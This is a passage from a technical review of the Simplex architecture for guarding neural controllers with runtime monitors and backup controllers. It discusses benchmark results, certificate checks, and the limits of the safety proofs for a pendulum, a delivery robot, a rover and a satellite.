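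Zhu and colleagues simulated each benchmark 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. On eight of them, the network alone sometimes reached an unsafe state, and the guard prevented these violations. The table shows six of the benchmarks. "Overhead" is the running time the guard adds, and the last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled.

| Benchmark (variables) | Unsafe runs without guard | Interventions | Overhead | Guarded network | Program alone |
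| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC motor (3) | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum (2) | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Pole on a cart (4) | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car (4) | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars (16) | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator (18) | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guarded network settled faster than the program alone on all 15 benchmarks, so the network was worth keeping. The median overhead was about 5 per cent. The paper calls the overhead low, which is accurate for most of the benchmarks but not for the oscillator, where the network repeatedly crossed the safety boundary. About a quarter of the interventions there were unnecessary.

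A more flexible certificate can describe a larger recoverable set, but it takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4 per cent but raised the overhead from 7 to 27 per cent. For the platoon of 8 cars, the solver found no certificate of degree 8 within two hours.

Replacing the guard can be quicker than retraining the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, a network trained for the lighter one failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. They synthesised a new guard in under 10 minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The new guard prevented the failures but intervened almost nine times per run.

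The proofs apply to a simplified model. Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as sine with polynomials and advance the state in steps of 0.01 seconds by Euler's method, which they acknowledge can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. The model can include bounded disturbances, but they propose to estimate the bounds by fitting a normal distribution. Because a normal distribution is unbounded, a disturbance can exceed the estimate, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

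### Path tracking and the cost of switching

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on a delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path, because the pavement is about 2 metres wide. The backup steers towards a point 1 metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The neural controller learned from recordings of other controllers.

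They estimated the recoverable set from about 1.2 million simulations of the backup, with different start states and random paths. In the region they selected, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. At full speed it can move 0.05 metres between checks, so the monitor switches to the backup at 0.631 metres, or earlier if the robot's heading is too far off. The backup then keeps control for 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to return to the path in the simulations.

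The table gives results for a track with right-angled corners in a more detailed simulator, with 30 runs per controller. To provoke failures, Jäger and colleagues also used a network whose training they had stopped early.

| Controller | Greatest distance from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Trained network with backup | 0.708 | 0.492 |
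| Half-trained network alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Half-trained network with backup | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Backup alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.734 | 0.949 |

The backup kept both networks within 1 metre, but the trained network lost nearly all its speed advantage over the backup. The main reason is probably the long dwell time of 12.45 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections between corners are only 7.5 or 10 metres long. On a gently curving track, the trained network averaged 0.544 metres per second alone and 0.543 with the backup, because it rarely needed the backup.

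Regulated pure pursuit, a conventional controller, was almost twice as fast as the guarded network and also stayed within 1 metre. The guard can cancel out the gain that justified using a neural controller, so a team should compare the guarded network with a conventional controller before adopting it.

Both guarded networks also exceeded 0.681 metres, which would have been impossible if the recoverable set had been correct. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger deviation to sharp turns that their simulations had not covered. The networks stayed within the 1-metre limit only because it left some margin. Estimating a recoverable set from simulations does not prove that it is correct, and this one failed on the first track with corners.

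### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built the architecture into two physical machines. In each, one chip runs two isolated virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. One contains the neural network, and the other contains the monitor and the backup. Only the second can control the motors, so the network can only propose commands.

On a pendulum at the end of a rotating arm, the safe side updates the motor command every 4 milliseconds. The recoverable set is the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1 around the upright position, where x lists the angles and angular velocities and P is a fixed matrix. The backup takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. In one test, someone pushed the pendulum, the network made it less stable, and the backup steadied it before returning control.

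This monitor tests the current state. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee would require testing the predicted next state, but they left this out to save computing time. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set and that testing only the current state never caused a problem in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but the switching rule has not been proved for it.

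In 10,000 measurements, the longest delay between sending the state to the network and receiving a command was 3.976 milliseconds, which left only 0.024 milliseconds of the control period. The monitor detects missing commands and can switch to the backup controller, so a late command need not be dangerous. But if commands were often late, the network would spend little time in control.

The second machine was a rover that drives along a corridor. A laser scanner measures distances every 100 milliseconds, and the safe side limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second near obstacles and to 1 metre per second when they are closer. If an obstacle is even closer, the rover stops, and a person has to confirm before the network regains control. Nesti and colleagues set the distance thresholds by experiment. The rover stopped without a collision when they drove it towards a wall at about 3 metres per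 second, and it triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds when someone threw a box in front of it.

### Checking certificates during operation

A barrier certificate can be a neural network, which can represent more complicated shapes than a polynomial but is harder to verify. Henzinger and colleagues check such a certificate during operation, and only near the machine's current state. Their monitor computes which states the machine could reach within a fixed time, given the limits on its commands. If any of these states is unsafe, the monitor finds the part of the certified region's boundary that lies within the reachable set and checks the certificate's conditions there. The check is fast because the certificate is linear in each small region where no ReLU switches between active and inactive.

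The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a command every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds and refuted the largest in 6 seconds. It timed out after two hours on a fourth, which had 8 layers of 16 neurons. During operation, the monitor found violations in both the refuted certificate and the undecided one.

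The lookahead check raised more warnings when it looked further ahead. For the refuted certificate, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that the certificate fails at some state the satellite could reach, not that the satellite is about to become unsafe.

The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, and that a fail-safe response may then come too late. The method also doesn't supply a backup, so someone still has to provide one and prove that it works from the state in which the warning arrives.

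### Recoverable sets for the current situation

A recoverable set that must hold in every situation is often small. A robot can recover from a larger deviation on a straight path than on a tight curve, but a single set for all paths must be small enough for the tightest curve. In 2026, Jäger and colleagues addressed this by dividing the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computing a separate set for each before deployment.

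They first find an ellipsoid around the path within which the backup controller converges for every curvature. Then, for each range of curvatures, they divide the other states into cells and compute where the backup can take the robot from each cell. They add a cell to the set for that range if the robot stays within 1 metre of the path and ends up in the ellipsoid. During operation, the monitor looks up the curvatures on the next stretch of path and uses only the states in all the corresponding sets.

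The design also allows several backup controllers, for example with different speeds. The neural controller may act if at least one backup can recover from the predicted next state. Control returns to the neural controller once the robot is well inside the ellipsoid, so the design needs no fixed dwell time.

Jäger and colleagues tested the system in two simulators and on a real robot. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and that the system successfully guarded a neural controller trained to imitate another controller. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the control period. One part of the timing still depends on testing, because they used the more detailed simulator to find how far ahead the monitor must predict when the real dynamics differ from the model.

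The safety argument also appears to have a gap when the curvature changes during a recovery. Each proof covers a single range of curvatures, so a state that belongs to two sets may not be safe if the path switches from one range to the other. Suppose that on dry rails a backup takes the cart from 3 to 4 and then back to 0. On wet rails it takes the cart from 3 back to 0, but from 4 to 5. Position 3 is recoverable whether the rails stay dry or stay wet. But if they are dry for one step and then wet, the cart moves from 3 to 4 and then to 5. To close the gap, the reachability computation would have to let the curvature change during the recovery.

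### Whether the neural controller needs verification

The switching rule places no condition on how the network chooses its commands, so the safety proof needs no analysis of the network's weights. But the proof does assume a limit on what those commands can do before the next check. In the rover example, the argument for that limit relied on a property of the network. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety distances at the sides small to avoid unnecessary stops in the narrow corridor. They considered these distances sufficient because the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the output. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, but the justification for the side distances no longer applied. If the safe side enforced the speed limit, the distances would be justified again without any analysis of the network.

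The network must also be unable to disable the monitor or send commands directly to the motors. Isolated virtual machines help, but they share a chip, so a hardware fault can stop both. The network can also use up something the backup needs. If it drains the battery until the brakes no longer work, the backup fails in a state that the proof counts as recoverable. The state must therefore include the battery's charge.

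The monitor and the backup both rely on the estimated state, so a wrong estimate can cause both to fail at the same time. The rover's monitor and backup use only the laser scanner, and only the network uses the camera. This separation is harder to maintain when the safety property depends on recognising objects. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large pre-trained models to interpret their surroundings, and note that perception errors carry over into the description of the state. If that description omits a pedestrian, the monitor will not switch to the backup to avoid them. Separate monitors of the model's validity can detect some errors, but perhaps too late for the backup to help.

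Verifying the network can still be worthwhile, because the monitor can then leave it in control in more states. With a check every second step, the monitor can leave an unverified network in control only at position 0. Once a solver has proved that the cart's usual policy never picks "go" at 3 or 4, the monitor can leave that policy in control throughout R, and the backup never has to intervene as long as the model is accurate.
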